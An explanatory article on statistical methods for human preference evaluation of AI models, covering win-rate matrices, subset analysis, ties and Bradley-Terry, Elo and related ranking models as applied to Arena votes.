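# Win-rate matrices and subset analysis in human preference evaluation of AI models

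## What a win-rate matrix is and what it means to condition on a subset

In human preference evaluation of AI models, a win-rate matrix is a table that shows how often each model beats each of the others. People read two models' answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Evaluators compute a ranking from many such choices. They also condition on a subset, which means recomputing the table from only part of the data, such as mathematics questions or doctors' votes, to find out where a model does well and possibly why.

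The best-known source of these votes is Arena, a website that opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported that by January 2024 some 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

### Why a choice and not a score

Arena asks each visitor to choose between two answers, which requires no shared scale. Chiang and colleagues decided against having visitors mark each answer out of ten because strangers have no common grading rubric, so the same answer could get a seven from one person and a five from another.

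People also seem to choose faster than they score, and with fewer mistakes. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk did seven tasks, with 100 workers per task, each randomly assigned to give numbers or compare pairs. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors. For distances between cities, the error was 46% with numbers and 17% with direct comparisons, and the median time fell from 305 seconds to 84. Two of the tasks were closest to judging a chatbot because they had no right answer, so the researchers could only measure how often people disagreed. Comparing helped much less on these tasks, with disagreement falling from 31% to 29% for advertising taglines and from 27% to 22% for the relevance of search results.

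Professional translators show a similarly modest gain in agreement when they compare translations. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), the same translators marked errors in one translation at a time and, separately, chose the better of two translations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was higher for the choice between two, rising from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German. Choosing also cost about a third less than marking errors. Lower cost and the lack of a common scale are therefore stronger reasons to use comparison than agreement among judges.

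A single comparison yields only one bit of information, as Shah and colleagues put it. A vote for A over B doesn't show how much better A's answer was, or whether either answer was any good.

### What a battle records and how battles fill the table

In a battle, a person sees two models' answers to the same prompt and may vote. A vote for one of the models is decisive; the other options are "tie" and "both are bad". The company behind Arena, then called LMArena, released about 140,000 battles from April to July 2025 (LMArena, 2025). Each row of the dataset contains the two models' names, the outcome, the conversation on both sides, counts of length and formatting, tags such as "math" or "creative writing", and a session number. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the person casts it before the models' names appear.

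To build the matrix, an analyst groups the battles by pair of models. If model i won w of its n battles against model j, cell (i, j) holds w/n. When every vote is decisive, cells (i, j) and (j, i) add up to 100%. A second table of the same shape holds the number of battles for each pair, because a 60% win rate looks the same in the matrix whether it comes from 10 votes or 1,000.

Pairs of models seldom get equal numbers of battles. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so nine models make 36 pairs and 50 models make 1,225. The first Arena ranking, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), used 4,700 votes for nine models, an average of about 130 per pair. The votes were spread unevenly because the organisers at first favoured pairings they expected to be strong, then switched to drawing pairs at random, and added one model near the end. Later they concentrated votes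 on pairs of similar strength, where the outcome was least certain.

The cells are also based on mostly different prompts. People almost never put the same prompt to two different pairs of models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a description of the 2025 release. When A and B have different win rates against C, some of the difference may come from the prompts.

### Ties

Ties are too common to ignore. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three Arena datasets in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, and 30% to 40% of the battles were ties. Analysts usually drop ties or give each model half a win.

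Suppose 100 battles between A and B produce 42 wins for A, 28 wins for B, 20 ties and 10 votes of "both are bad". If the analyst drops the 30 undecided battles, A's win rate is 42/70, or 60%. If the analyst counts each of them as half a win for both models, it is 57/100, or 57%. LMSYS dropped ties from the first Arena matrix. Stanford AIMS Lab gives half a point for a tie but nothing for "both are bad". Applying that rule to both models gives A 52% and B 38%, which add up to 90% instead of 100%.

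Counting a tie as half a win for each model never changes which model leads within a pair. It does move the win rate towards 50%, and more so where ties are frequent, which affects comparisons between subsets. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, while how close the two models were in the ranking made almost no difference. With half-wins, the win rates in a table built from easy prompts will therefore be closer to 50%, partly because people declare more ties on those prompts and not only because the models perform more alike.

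### How far to trust one cell

Each cell is an estimate from a sample of votes. If n people vote independently and the true chance of a win is p, the standard error of the observed win rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is roughly how far the observed rate typically falls from the true one. It is largest at p = 50%, where it equals 1/(2√n).

| Votes in the cell | Standard error | 95% range around an observed 50% |
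|---|---|---|
| 19 | 11.5 points | 28% to 72% |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 36% to 64% |
| 1,300 | 1.4 points | 47% to 53% |

With 19 votes, an even split can occur when one model is clearly better. The formula applies most directly when the analyst has dropped ties, so that n is the number of decisive votes.

Each subset contains only some of the votes, so its win rates are less precise. If a pair of models has 1,300 votes spread evenly over 26 topics, each topic has only 50. The difference in win rate between two such topics has a standard error of about 10 points, so a gap of 15 points could easily be chance. Even if topic makes no difference, one or two of the 26 topics should fall outside their 95% range.

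For small cells, even these ranges are slightly too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known true values. At 100 observations, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The textbook interval fails more obviously when results are lopsided. It runs from 69% to 101% for 17 wins in 20, and has no width for 20 wins in 20. The Wilson interval, one of the replacements that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 64% to 95% in the first case.

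Some votes are also not independent. In the data from LMArena, about 70% of votes were the first in their session, but one session had 118 votes. Arena draws new models after every vote, so a session's votes mostly fall in different cells and should have little effect on any one cell. A few very active voters can have a larger effect on totals that combine many cells.

### Why raw win rates mislead

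A model's raw win rate is its wins divided by all its battles, which can be calculated without the matrix. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025) warn in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* that this rate depends on the opponents. It can even reverse the order of two models, as in this invented example, where C is a strong opponent and D a weak one.

| | Against C | Against D | Raw win rate | Average win rate |
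|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 of 180 (45%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | 98 of 200 (49%) | 65% |
| B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 144 of 180 (80%) | 152 of 200 (76%) | 60% |

A does better than B against both C and D, yet B's raw win rate is 27 points higher. This happens because nine tenths of A's battles were against the strong opponent, while nine tenths of B's were against the weak one. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Collecting more votes in the same proportions doesn't fix it, because multiplying every count by 100 leaves the raw win rates unchanged.

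The average win rate, which gives each opponent equal weight, restores the order. But it counts B's 20 votes against C as much as its 180 against D, even though B's 40% win rate against C has a standard error of 11 points. If these were real votes, the table would not be enough to conclude that A is better than B against C. The average also requires a win rate against every opponent. Arena instead bases its rankings on the Bradley-Terry model, which fits one score per model to all the battles together.

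Arena's pairing policy creates this problem in practice. When models mostly face opponents of similar strength, strong and weak models both have raw win rates near 50%.

### Conditioning on a subset

Conditioning on a subset means keeping only the battles that share a stated property and rebuilding both the win-rate matrix and the table of battle counts from them. For example, an analyst who conditions on French prompts can use the rebuilt tables to rank the models on French prompts alone.

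The full table and the subset tables fit together exactly. Divide the battles between A and B into groups, so that each battle falls into one group only. A's pooled win rate is then the average of its win rates in the groups, weighted by votes:

pooled win rate = (n₁/n) × p₁ + (n₂/n) × p₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of votes in the first group, p₁ is A's win rate there, and n is the total. (Tags that overlap, such as "hard" and "math", don't satisfy the condition, and their cells won't average to the pooled one.)

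The pooled cell can change even when neither model has. Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles against model B on coding prompts and 45% on everything else. If coding makes up a fifth of the battles, A's pooled win rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 45% = 48%, and B leads. If coding grows to half of the battles, A's pooled win rate rises to 52.5%, and A leads.

The mix of prompts on Arena does shift. LMArena compared data from before and after a May 2025 redesign of the site and found a substantial rise in hard prompts and coding prompts. Prompts tagged as instruction following became rarer, but mostly because the company had replaced the language model that assigns the tags with a stricter one. Changing the tagging model alters the subset cells but not the pooled cell, which still includes every vote. Interpreting a trend within a category therefore requires knowing whether the users or the labels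 changed.

A cell's overall win rate is a weighted average of its win rates in each group, so if A beats B in every group, A also beats B overall. Simpson's paradox can still occur when comparing different cells, such as A's win rate against C and B's win rate against C, because the two cells may contain different mixes of prompts.

### Prompt, answers, voter

An analyst can select battles by a property of the prompt, of the answers or of the voter, and the three support different conclusions.

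A prompt feature, such as topic, language or difficulty, is the same for both models in a battle, so it can't favour one side by itself. If a hard question lowers the quality of both answers by the same amount, the difference between them doesn't change. The chance of winning doesn't change either, in any statistical model where the vote depends on that difference. Standard choice models work this way. For example, in the one described in the documentation for Stata, a statistics package, a variable that all the options share can act only through coefficients that differ between options. Prompt features likewise change how much the models' differences matter and which of those differences affect the vote.

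Chiang and colleagues compared two models from 2023, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with a language model rather than people as the judge. GPT-4's win rate was 97% on programming games in Python, 58% on travel itineraries and 53% on film recommendations. With 30 prompts, the 53% has a standard error of 9 points. The gap between games and films is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between travel and films could be. Results like these show where one model is stronger, but not what in its answers the judge preferred.

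A subset can be defined by a response feature, such as length or the use of bold text, which can differ between the two answers. Suppose A beats B in 60% of 1,000 battles. In 800 of them A wrote the longer answer and won 65%; in the other 200 B wrote the longer answer and A won only 40%. The longer answer wins more often, whichever model wrote it. But voters may like length for its own sake, or the longer answer may have contained more of what they needed, and the split can't separate these explanations. The models produce the feature that defines the subset, whereas the opening prompt is written before either model answers. Style control, which adjusts rankings for such features, has the same problem.

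A voter's profession, age or country is again the same for both sides, so it too can affect the win rate only by changing which differences between the models count. *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, a guide to software for paired comparisons, accordingly treats judge effects as effects of the contest, not of the players. Selecting by voter can reveal that groups of people want different things from an answer, or that some notice faults that others miss. Chiang and colleagues tested the second possibility by having graduate students re-judge a random sample of Arena battles and check the facts with a search engine. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against Llama-2-13b was 81% with the original voters and 89% and 87% with two of the students. The researchers attributed the gap mostly to ordinary users' mistakes and to factual errors those users had overlooked.

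That comparison isolates the effect of changing the judges unusually well, because the prompts and answers stayed the same. On Arena itself, voters write the prompts. Doctors who vote there presumably ask more medical questions than other people, so a table of their votes would reflect both what they value in an answer and what they ask about.

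## Chatbot Arena: from win rates to a ranking with error bars

LMSYS, the university research group that ran Arena, published the site's first ranking in early May 2023, about a week after the site opened. The group wanted a method that could rank many models without votes on every pair, place a new model after relatively few battles, and put all the models in a single order. A win-rate matrix alone can't do this, because some of its cells may be empty and even a full matrix needn't imply a single order.

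Chiang and colleagues therefore borrowed the Elo system from chess, which reduces each player to one number, R. The difference between two players' numbers predicts the result:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Vicuna-13b, which LMSYS had itself fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA, came first of the nine models with a rating of 1,169. Koala-13b was second with 1,082 and StableLM last with 858. By the formula, Vicuna should beat Koala 62% of the time and StableLM 86%.

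The team printed a matrix of observed win rates beside a matrix of the win rates implied by the ratings, and judged that the ratings predicted win rates "relatively well". They compared the matrices by eye, using the same votes that had produced the ratings. With an average of 130 votes per pair, a typical cell had a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the comparison could only have revealed large misfits. It was still the right kind of check, because a ranking alone doesn't show how well one number per model describes the votes.

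### Elo depends on the order of the votes

An Elo rating changes after every battle. If the formula gave A an expected score of E and A's actual score was S (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), then

new R_A = old R_A + K × (S − E)

and B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. The constant K sets the size of the step.

Suppose A and B both start at 1,000 and K is 32. If A wins the first battle, A rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. The formula now gives A a 54.6% chance of winning the second battle, so if B wins it, A loses 17.5 points and ends at 998.5, against 1,001.5 for B. If B had won first and A second, A would have ended ahead. Longer runs have a much larger effect. If A wins ten battles and B then wins ten, B ends about 130 points ahead.

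Counting recent games more heavily makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes over time. A language model with fixed weights doesn't improve between battles, so the order of the votes shouldn't matter. LMSYS first addressed this by recalculating the ratings for 1,000 random orders of the same votes and combining the results. This made the ratings stable, but the error bars LMSYS took from the same runs were too wide because they described the uncertainty of a single Elo run.

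In December 2023, with 130,000 votes on more than 40 models, Chiang and colleagues replaced Elo with the Bradley-Terry model. Bradley-Terry uses the same formula for the chance of winning, but it gives each model one fixed rating, chosen so that the ratings together make all the observed votes most probable. The average ratings hardly moved and the order was almost the same. The error bars improved, becoming visibly wider for models that had joined recently and had few votes.

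Fixed ratings only make sense for models that don't change, so LMSYS also stopped pooling votes for different versions of the same product. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a rating of 1,201 and the June version 1,152, which implies that people would prefer the older version 57% of the time. Visitors might have liked it better, but the mix of people and prompts might also have changed over the summer, and the March version had not been compared with the models that joined after July. LMSYS put it back online to find out, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well. Companies can also change a hosted model without telling anyone, in which case its rating combines votes for two different models.

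### The Bradley-Terry model

The 2024 paper by Chiang and colleagues sets out the method formally. Let H be 1 if the first model in a pair wins and 0 if the second wins. (The paper's text has these the other way round from several of its equations.) The true win-rate matrix then consists of expected votes:

θ(i, j) = the average of H over all the battles that i and j might have

The Bradley-Terry model adds the assumption that every cell follows from one score per model, ξ:

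p(i, j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξ_i − ξ_j)))

Multiplying each score by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to a rating on the Elo scale. Adding the same constant to every rating doesn't change the predictions, since they depend only on differences.

Under this assumption, win odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, which correspond to gaps of 70 and 147 points. Even if A and C have never been compared directly, the rating model puts A 218 points above C. It predicts odds of 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, which means A beats C 77.8% of the time.

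If A and C do meet and A wins only 60%, the result is about 18 points below the predicted 77.8%. With 19 votes, the standard error around the prediction is 9.5 points, so the shortfall might be due to chance, especially as the 60% and 70% behind that prediction are themselves estimates. With 1,300 votes per pair, chance could not explain it. Either C does unusually well against A, or the three pairs faced different kinds of prompts. In both cases, no three ratings can reproduce all three win rates, so the fitted ratings can only approximate them.

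### What the fitted ratings reproduce

The compromise follows a simple rule. Suppose model i has won w_ij of its n_ij battles against j. The fit maximises the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the ratings assign to all the votes together:

L = sum over pairs of [w_ij ln p_ij + (n_ij − w_ij) ln(1 − p_ij)]

If ξ_i rises slightly, L changes at the rate

sum over opponents j of (w_ij − n_ij p_ij)

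because the slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), which cancels the denominators. At the maximum this rate is zero for every model, so

sum over j of w_ij = sum over j of n_ij p_ij

The left side is the number of battles that i actually won. The right side is the number that the ratings predict it would win against the same opponents, the same number of times. The fit therefore gets every model's total exactly right, but it can get every single cell wrong. The example shows this if each pair has 100 votes:

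| | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 53.4% |
| B against C | 70% | 63.4% |
| A against C | 60% | 66.6% |

A has 120 wins in both columns, B has 110 and C has 70, yet each cell is off by 6.6 points. The fitted ratings put A 24 points above B and B 96 points above C. Anyone who wants to know whether A really beats B only 53% of the time has to look at the matrix. (An appendix to the paper proposes another score, built directly from the odds in the cells, which doesn't assume the logistic formula and can cope with cycles.)

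When every pair of models has the same number of battles, the rule also implies that the Bradley-Terry order is the order of average win rates. Dividing both sides by a model's total number of battles shows that its average win rate equals its average predicted win rate. If model i is rated higher than model k, i has the higher predicted win rate against any third model, and when the two meet, i's predicted win rate is above 50% and k's is below. So i's predicted average is higher, and therefore its observed average is too. In the example, the averages are 60% for A, 55% for B and 35% for C.

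With equal counts, then, the model adds a scale and predictions for individual pairs but doesn't change the order. It is more useful when the counts are unequal or some cells are empty. In the Simpson's paradox example, A mostly faced a strong opponent and B a weak one, so B's raw win rate was 27 percentage points higher. A Bradley-Terry fit to those votes puts A about 45 points above B, although the two were never compared directly.

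### Weighting votes so that pairs count equally

Unequal counts can still distort the ranking when the model doesn't fit the data. Take the same three win rates of 60%, 70% and 60%, but suppose the platform has shown A against B 100 times and each of them against C 1,000 times. The fit now depends mostly on the results against C, where B did better, so it puts B 50 points above A. With equal counts, A was 24 points ahead.

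If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true, this could happen only by chance, since any mix of pairs would lead to the same ratings. Because the model is only an approximation, the ranking depends partly on the pairing policy. Chiang and colleagues remove that dependence by dividing each vote's contribution to the log-likelihood by the platform's probability of drawing that pair. Votes on a pair drawn a tenth as often count ten times as much. In the example, this restores the equal-count result, with A ahead by 24 points.

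The paper estimates the win-rate matrix in the same way. If P_t(i, j) is the probability of drawing the pair at battle t, the estimate after T battles is

estimated θ(i, j) = (1/T) × sum, over the battles that i won against j, of 1/P_t(i, j)

A pair with a 10% chance of selection should come up about 100 times in 1,000 battles. If model i wins 60 of those, each win is divided by 0.1 and so counts as 10, which makes the estimate 600/1,000 = 60%. Dividing by the selection probability keeps the estimate right on average even if the platform changes its pairing policy partway through.

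In any one sample, though, the weighted estimate can be worse than the ordinary share. If the pair happens to come up 110 times and i wins 66, the ordinary share is still 60%, but the weighted estimate is 66%. Wins divided by battles seems more sensible for reading a single cell. The weighting is needed when many cells are combined into one score.

It also magnifies chance errors in pairs with few votes. In the example, 100 votes between A and B carry as much weight as 1,000 votes against C, so chance errors in those 100 count ten times as much. The error bars have to allow for this.

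### Error bars for a model that may be wrong

Error bars for a fit like this usually come from how sharply the log-likelihood falls away from its peak. A sharp peak means that even slightly different ratings would fit the votes much worse, so the uncertainty is small. But this calculation is valid only if the statistical model is true and each vote counts once.

"Sandwich" error bars drop both conditions. They combine the sharpness of the peak, J, with the actual scatter of the individual votes around the predictions, V, as

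J⁻¹ V J⁻¹

The name comes from V's position between two copies of J⁻¹. If the model is right and the votes are unweighted, V equals J, and the formula reduces to the usual J⁻¹. For 100 evenly split votes that each have a weight of 10, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points for the win rate, because it treats them as 1,000 votes. The sandwich formula gives 5 points, which is correct for 100 votes.

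When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, these error bars cover the scores that would fit best if Arena had unlimited votes and every pair were equally common. They can't cover the true scores, because there are none. In the example of A, B and C, the error bars around A's 24-point lead would shrink towards zero with more votes, but the prediction that A beats B 53.4% of the time would still be wrong.

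Chiang and colleagues compared the sandwich formula with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the votes and refits the ratings. On 213,576 real votes, the two methods gave nearly the same intervals. The sandwich intervals were somewhat wider but more stable in small samples, and narrower in large ones, so the team chose them. In simulations with known scores, these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, regardless of the number of models. The simulations generated votes from a Bradley-Terry model, so they did not test whether the formula works when that model is wrong. The evidence that it does comes from statistical theory from the 1960s and 1980s.

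### From intervals to ranks

A list sorted by score looks more certain than it is. The 2024 paper instead gives each model an approximate rank:

approximate rank = 1 + the number of models whose interval lies wholly above this model's interval

Several models can share a rank. For the rule to be reliable across a whole leaderboard, all the true scores have to lie inside their intervals at the same time, so the paper widens the intervals. With 95% intervals, there is then at least a 95% chance that no model is ranked below its true position. This guarantee doesn't cover models ranked above their true position.

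As a result, the rule favours models with few votes. In a leaderboard from autumn 2026, Arena gave an OpenAI model and a Moonshot model the same score, 1,485. The OpenAI model had about 44,000 votes and an interval of ±4, and the Moonshot model had 4,000 votes and an interval of ±10. Twelve models had intervals wholly above the OpenAI model's, but only eight had intervals wholly above the Moonshot model's. The 2024 rule would therefore rank the OpenAI model 13th and the Moonshot model 9th, purely because the Moonshot model had fewer votes.

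Arena now lists models in order of score, each with its own rank and a "rank spread" from the best to the worst position that the intervals allow. The best position is the old approximate rank. The worst position is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit. The spread is 13 to 34 for the OpenAI model and 9 to 50 for the Moonshot model, so readers can see that the Moonshot model's rank is less certain.

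### Choosing which pairs to show

The platform decides which models meet, so it can spend votes where they are most useful. Chiang and colleagues proposed drawing each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow its interval. If a cell's votes have standard deviation s and there are n of them, that gain is

s/√n − s/√(n + 1)

The gain falls quickly as votes accumulate, so the rule picks a pair with 10 votes about 30 times as often as an equally variable pair with 100.

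The team tested the rule by simulating votes from ratings that it had fitted to the 213,576 real ones:

| Target | Random pairs | Active sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Win-rate matrix, to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 votes | 4,400 votes |
| Bradley-Terry scores, to a precision of 0.3 | 17,200 votes | 16,400 votes |

Random pairing needed over 50% more votes than active sampling to estimate the matrix, but only 5% more to estimate the scores. This is probably because a Bradley-Terry score uses all of a model's battles, so having few votes for a few pairs does little harm. Active sampling is therefore mainly useful to people who want to read the matrix itself. However, the simulation assumed the Bradley-Terry model was true, and a precision of 0.3 on the scores is about 52 rating points, far coarser than today's leaderboard.

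### Checks on the quality of the votes

This analysis assumes that the votes reflect how people judged the responses. Arena hides the models' names and uses a keyword filter to remove conversations that contain the name of a model or its maker, because the name could have influenced the vote. People can continue the conversation until they have a favourite.

Graduate students who re-judged battles and checked the facts agreed with the original voters in 72% to 83% of cases. Two students agreed with each other in 90% of the battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13b, and in 79% of those between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the crowd's votes were of decent quality.

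High agreement is easy to reach in these pairs, however, because GPT-4-Turbo was much the stronger model. Its win rate against Llama-2-13b was 81% with the original voters and 89% with one of the students. Two people voting independently at those rates would agree 75% of the time (0.81 × 0.89 + 0.19 × 0.11, using unrounded rates). The crowd and that student agreed 73% of the time. This comparison is rough because it ignores ties, and the other three crowd-student figures are 5 to 12 points above what independent voting would produce. But a test on two closely matched models would have shown much more about whether ordinary voters notice what careful ones do.

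The paper also tests a way to catch people who vote carelessly or in bad faith. For each vote, the method calculates how unusual it is among earlier votes on the same pair of models. It then combines each person's results and checks the total at five random moments, so that a cheat can't plan around the checks. The researchers tried it on 25 bad accounts they had identified by hand, for example because someone had typed "hi" 100 times, and on 25 normal ones. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 accounts, including 13 of the 25 bad ones (52%). The 12 it missed mostly belonged to people who behaved oddly only some of the time. The paper's 90% "true positive" figure refers to the share of flagged accounts that were bad.

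### Reading the leaderboard of November 2026

Arena has grown a lot since then. On November 22, 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put the company's annualised revenue from paid evaluations at $100 million.

The ratings still come from a Bradley-Terry fit, but with extra terms. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary chats with a single model into battles partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. When Arena began to count the votes in May, it added a term for each bias:

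log odds that i beats j = ξ_i − ξ_j + position effect + same-company effect

The fit estimates the two effects together with the scores, so a model doesn't gain from a lucky position. The added terms can't correct for the change in the mix of prompts. Prompts in these battles are longer, harder and more often about code.

Gemini 4 Carbon led the November table with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520 and Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder with 1,512 each. The formula turns the gaps into expected win rates:

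| Gap | Example | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7th and 10th | 50.3% |
| 7 points | 1st and 2nd | 51.0% |
| 15 points | 1st and 3rd | 52.2% |
| 30 points | 1st and about 12th | 54.3% |

These differences are so small that a person who compared the first model with the twelfth would prefer the twelfth almost half the time. Distinguishing a 51% win rate from an even split takes about 10,000 direct battles, but shortly before Neon joined the table, Arena had only 4,273 votes on Carbon against all opponents. At that point Carbon had a score of 1,526 ± 10 and Argon 1,522 ± 5, and both had a rank spread of 1 to 3. If the errors are roughly independent, the gap is 4 ± 11 points, so Carbon's expected win rate against Argon is between 49% and 52%.

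The table counts a tie as half a win, so 54.3% is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a tie. The gaps are larger in Arena's version without ties, where the top model's lead over a DeepSeek model in 100th place is 113 points instead of 87.

Large rating gaps depend more heavily on the Bradley-Terry assumption. All nine models from May 2023 are still on the list, between 393rd and 427th place, and voters have presumably never compared any of them directly with Gemini 4 Carbon. Their distance from it is calculated through a long chain of direct comparisons involving other models, multiplying the odds at each step, with no direct votes to check the result. The nine are still in almost the same order relative to each other as after the first week, when there were 4,700 votes. Only OpenAssistant's model and Alpaca, then third and fourth, have swapped places.

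## The same votes under other ranking rules

The Bradley-Terry model is one of several ways to turn votes into a ranking. Researchers have re-analysed Arena's votes with other rules, which treat ties differently, process the votes in sequence, or ignore the size of a majority. These rules usually rank most of the models in the same order. Some of the differences come from patterns in the win-rate matrix that one score per model can't express.

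### Giving ties their own probability

A Bradley-Terry fit that counts each tie as half a win can't predict how often two models will tie, but two older extensions of Bradley-Terry can, because they add a parameter ν for ties. Both write each model's strength as π = e^ξ, so the ordinary Bradley-Terry win probability is π_i/(π_i + π_j).

Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, assumes that a judge declares a tie when the difference between the two competitors is below a threshold:

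P(i wins) = π_i / (π_i + ν π_j)

P(j wins) = π_j / (ν π_i + π_j)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) π_i π_j / [(π_i + ν π_j)(ν π_i + π_j)]

Davidson's version, from 1970, treats the tie as a third option whose weight depends on the geometric mean of the two strengths:

P(i wins) = π_i / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j))

P(tie) = ν√(π_i π_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j))

Ties disappear when ν is 1 in the first version and 0 in the second. Suppose ν is set so that equally strong models tie 30% of the time, and model i is three times as strong as model j:

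| | i wins | Tie | j wins | Wins of i per win of j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 61.8% | 23.0% | 15.2% | 4.1 |
| Davidson | 54.7% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 3.0 |

In Davidson's version, the ratio of wins to losses equals the ratio of strengths whatever the value of ν. An analyst who assumes that version can therefore drop the ties and fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the rest. Under Rao-Kupper, dropping the ties exaggerates the gap in strength.

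Both formulas imply that ties become rarer as the gap between two models grows. Tang and colleagues found almost no such effect on Arena, where ties depended more on the prompt. A single value of ν for all pairs should therefore fit badly. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this by fitting both versions to 1,374,996 Arena votes on 129 models. Ties made up 20.4% of the votes, and the errors for ties were above 10%.

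They then let ν differ between pairs. Because 3,455 pairs had votes, a free parameter for each would have been too many, so they built each pair's value from k numbers per model:

ln ν_ij = g_i · φ_j + g_j · φ_i

The fit estimates the list g_i for each model, while the lists φ are fixed in advance. To measure fit, the researchers compared the predicted number of ties for each pair with the actual number, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. They also refitted the models on 90% of the data and predicted the remaining 10%:

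| Rao-Kupper version | Tie error, fitted data | Tie error, held-out data | Error over all outcomes, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tie parameter | 103.5 | 67.4 | 52.8 |
| 10 numbers per model | 23.1 | 32.1 | 32.7 |
| 20 numbers per model | 16.8 | 66.4 | 53.0 |

Using ten parameters per model halves the tie error on new data. Using twenty fits the old data even better but predicts new data no better than using a single parameter, which indicates overfitting. The paper's introduction reports a reduction in tie error of "two orders of magnitude", but the largest reduction in the table is a factor of six. The larger figure may refer to each model's overall share of ties, which is easier to match than the share for each pair of models.

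The gain is also much smaller when predicting a single vote. The average log-loss, a standard penalty for assigning a low probability to what happened, fell only from 1.0095 to 1.0055 with ten numbers per model. The error in the table is larger for pairs with many votes, where a small error in the tie rate adds up to many ties.

### Models that do well on the same prompts

Ameli and colleagues also allowed for models whose performances rise and fall together. In this version, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, each model's performance varies around a mean μ. The win probability depends on the difference between the means, divided by how much that difference varies:

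z_ij = (μ_i − μ_j)/√s_ij, where s_ij = variance of i + variance of j − 2 × covariance of i and j

Two models with similar strengths and weaknesses have a small s_ij, so a small difference in means can produce a lopsided win rate. If the means differ by 1, the better model wins 73% of the time when s_ij is 1 and 88% when it is 0.25. In every pair, the model with the higher mean still wins more than half the time, so this version can't produce a cycle.

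Adding correlations to the Bradley-Terry model with half-wins cut its error from 29.7 to 17.4 on the fitted data, but only from 27.4 to 27.1 on the held-out data. Correlations also changed the ranking more than the treatment of ties did, but the small improvement on held-out data gives little support for those changes. The researchers tested only one split of the data.

None of this changed the ranking much. The paper compares 30 versions of the ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and finds values between 0.96 and 1. At 0.96, two versions agree on 98% of the 8,256 pairs that 129 models make and disagree on about 165. The disagreements were mostly among lower-ranked models. Readers who only want to know which model is first can ignore them, but an explicit model of ties is better for predicting how often two models will tie.

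### Elo, Bradley-Terry and Glicko

The choice of algorithm can matter more than the treatment of ties. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared Elo and Bradley-Terry with Glicko and a Markov chain method. The Markov chain method simulates a random walk from model to model, usually moving towards the winner of a randomly chosen battle, and ranks models by how often the walk visits them.

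Glicko is a development of Elo that gives each player a rating R and a rating deviation σ, which measures how uncertain the rating is. The expected score of i against j is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g(σ_j)(R_i − R_j)/400))

where g(σ) = 1/√(1 + 3q²σ²/3.14²) and q = ln 10/400. The factor g is close to 1 when the opponent's rating is well established and smaller when it is not, so results against little-known opponents count for less. After a set of battles, the updates are

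new R_i = R_i + q/(1/σ_i² + 1/d²) × sum of g(σ_j)(S − E)

new σ_i = 1/√(1/σ_i² + 1/d²)

where S is the actual score and 1/d² = q² × sum of g(σ_j)²E(1 − E), which measures how informative the battles were. Suppose a new model with a deviation of 350 beats an established model that has the same rating and a deviation of 30. The new model gains 175 points and its deviation falls to 247. If its own deviation had been 30, it would have gained less than 3 points.

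Daynauth and colleagues used two datasets. The first had 244,978 Arena battles among 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 per model. The second came from an evaluation tool called SLAM and had 2,858 battles among 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model.

They judged the algorithms by three criteria. The first was transitivity, which means that when most voters prefer A to B and B to C, the ranking should list the three in that order. The second was prediction. They fitted each algorithm to three quarters of the battles, predicted how many of the rest each model would win, and scored the predictions from 0 to 1 with a measure called F1. The third was how much the predictions changed with the algorithm's settings.

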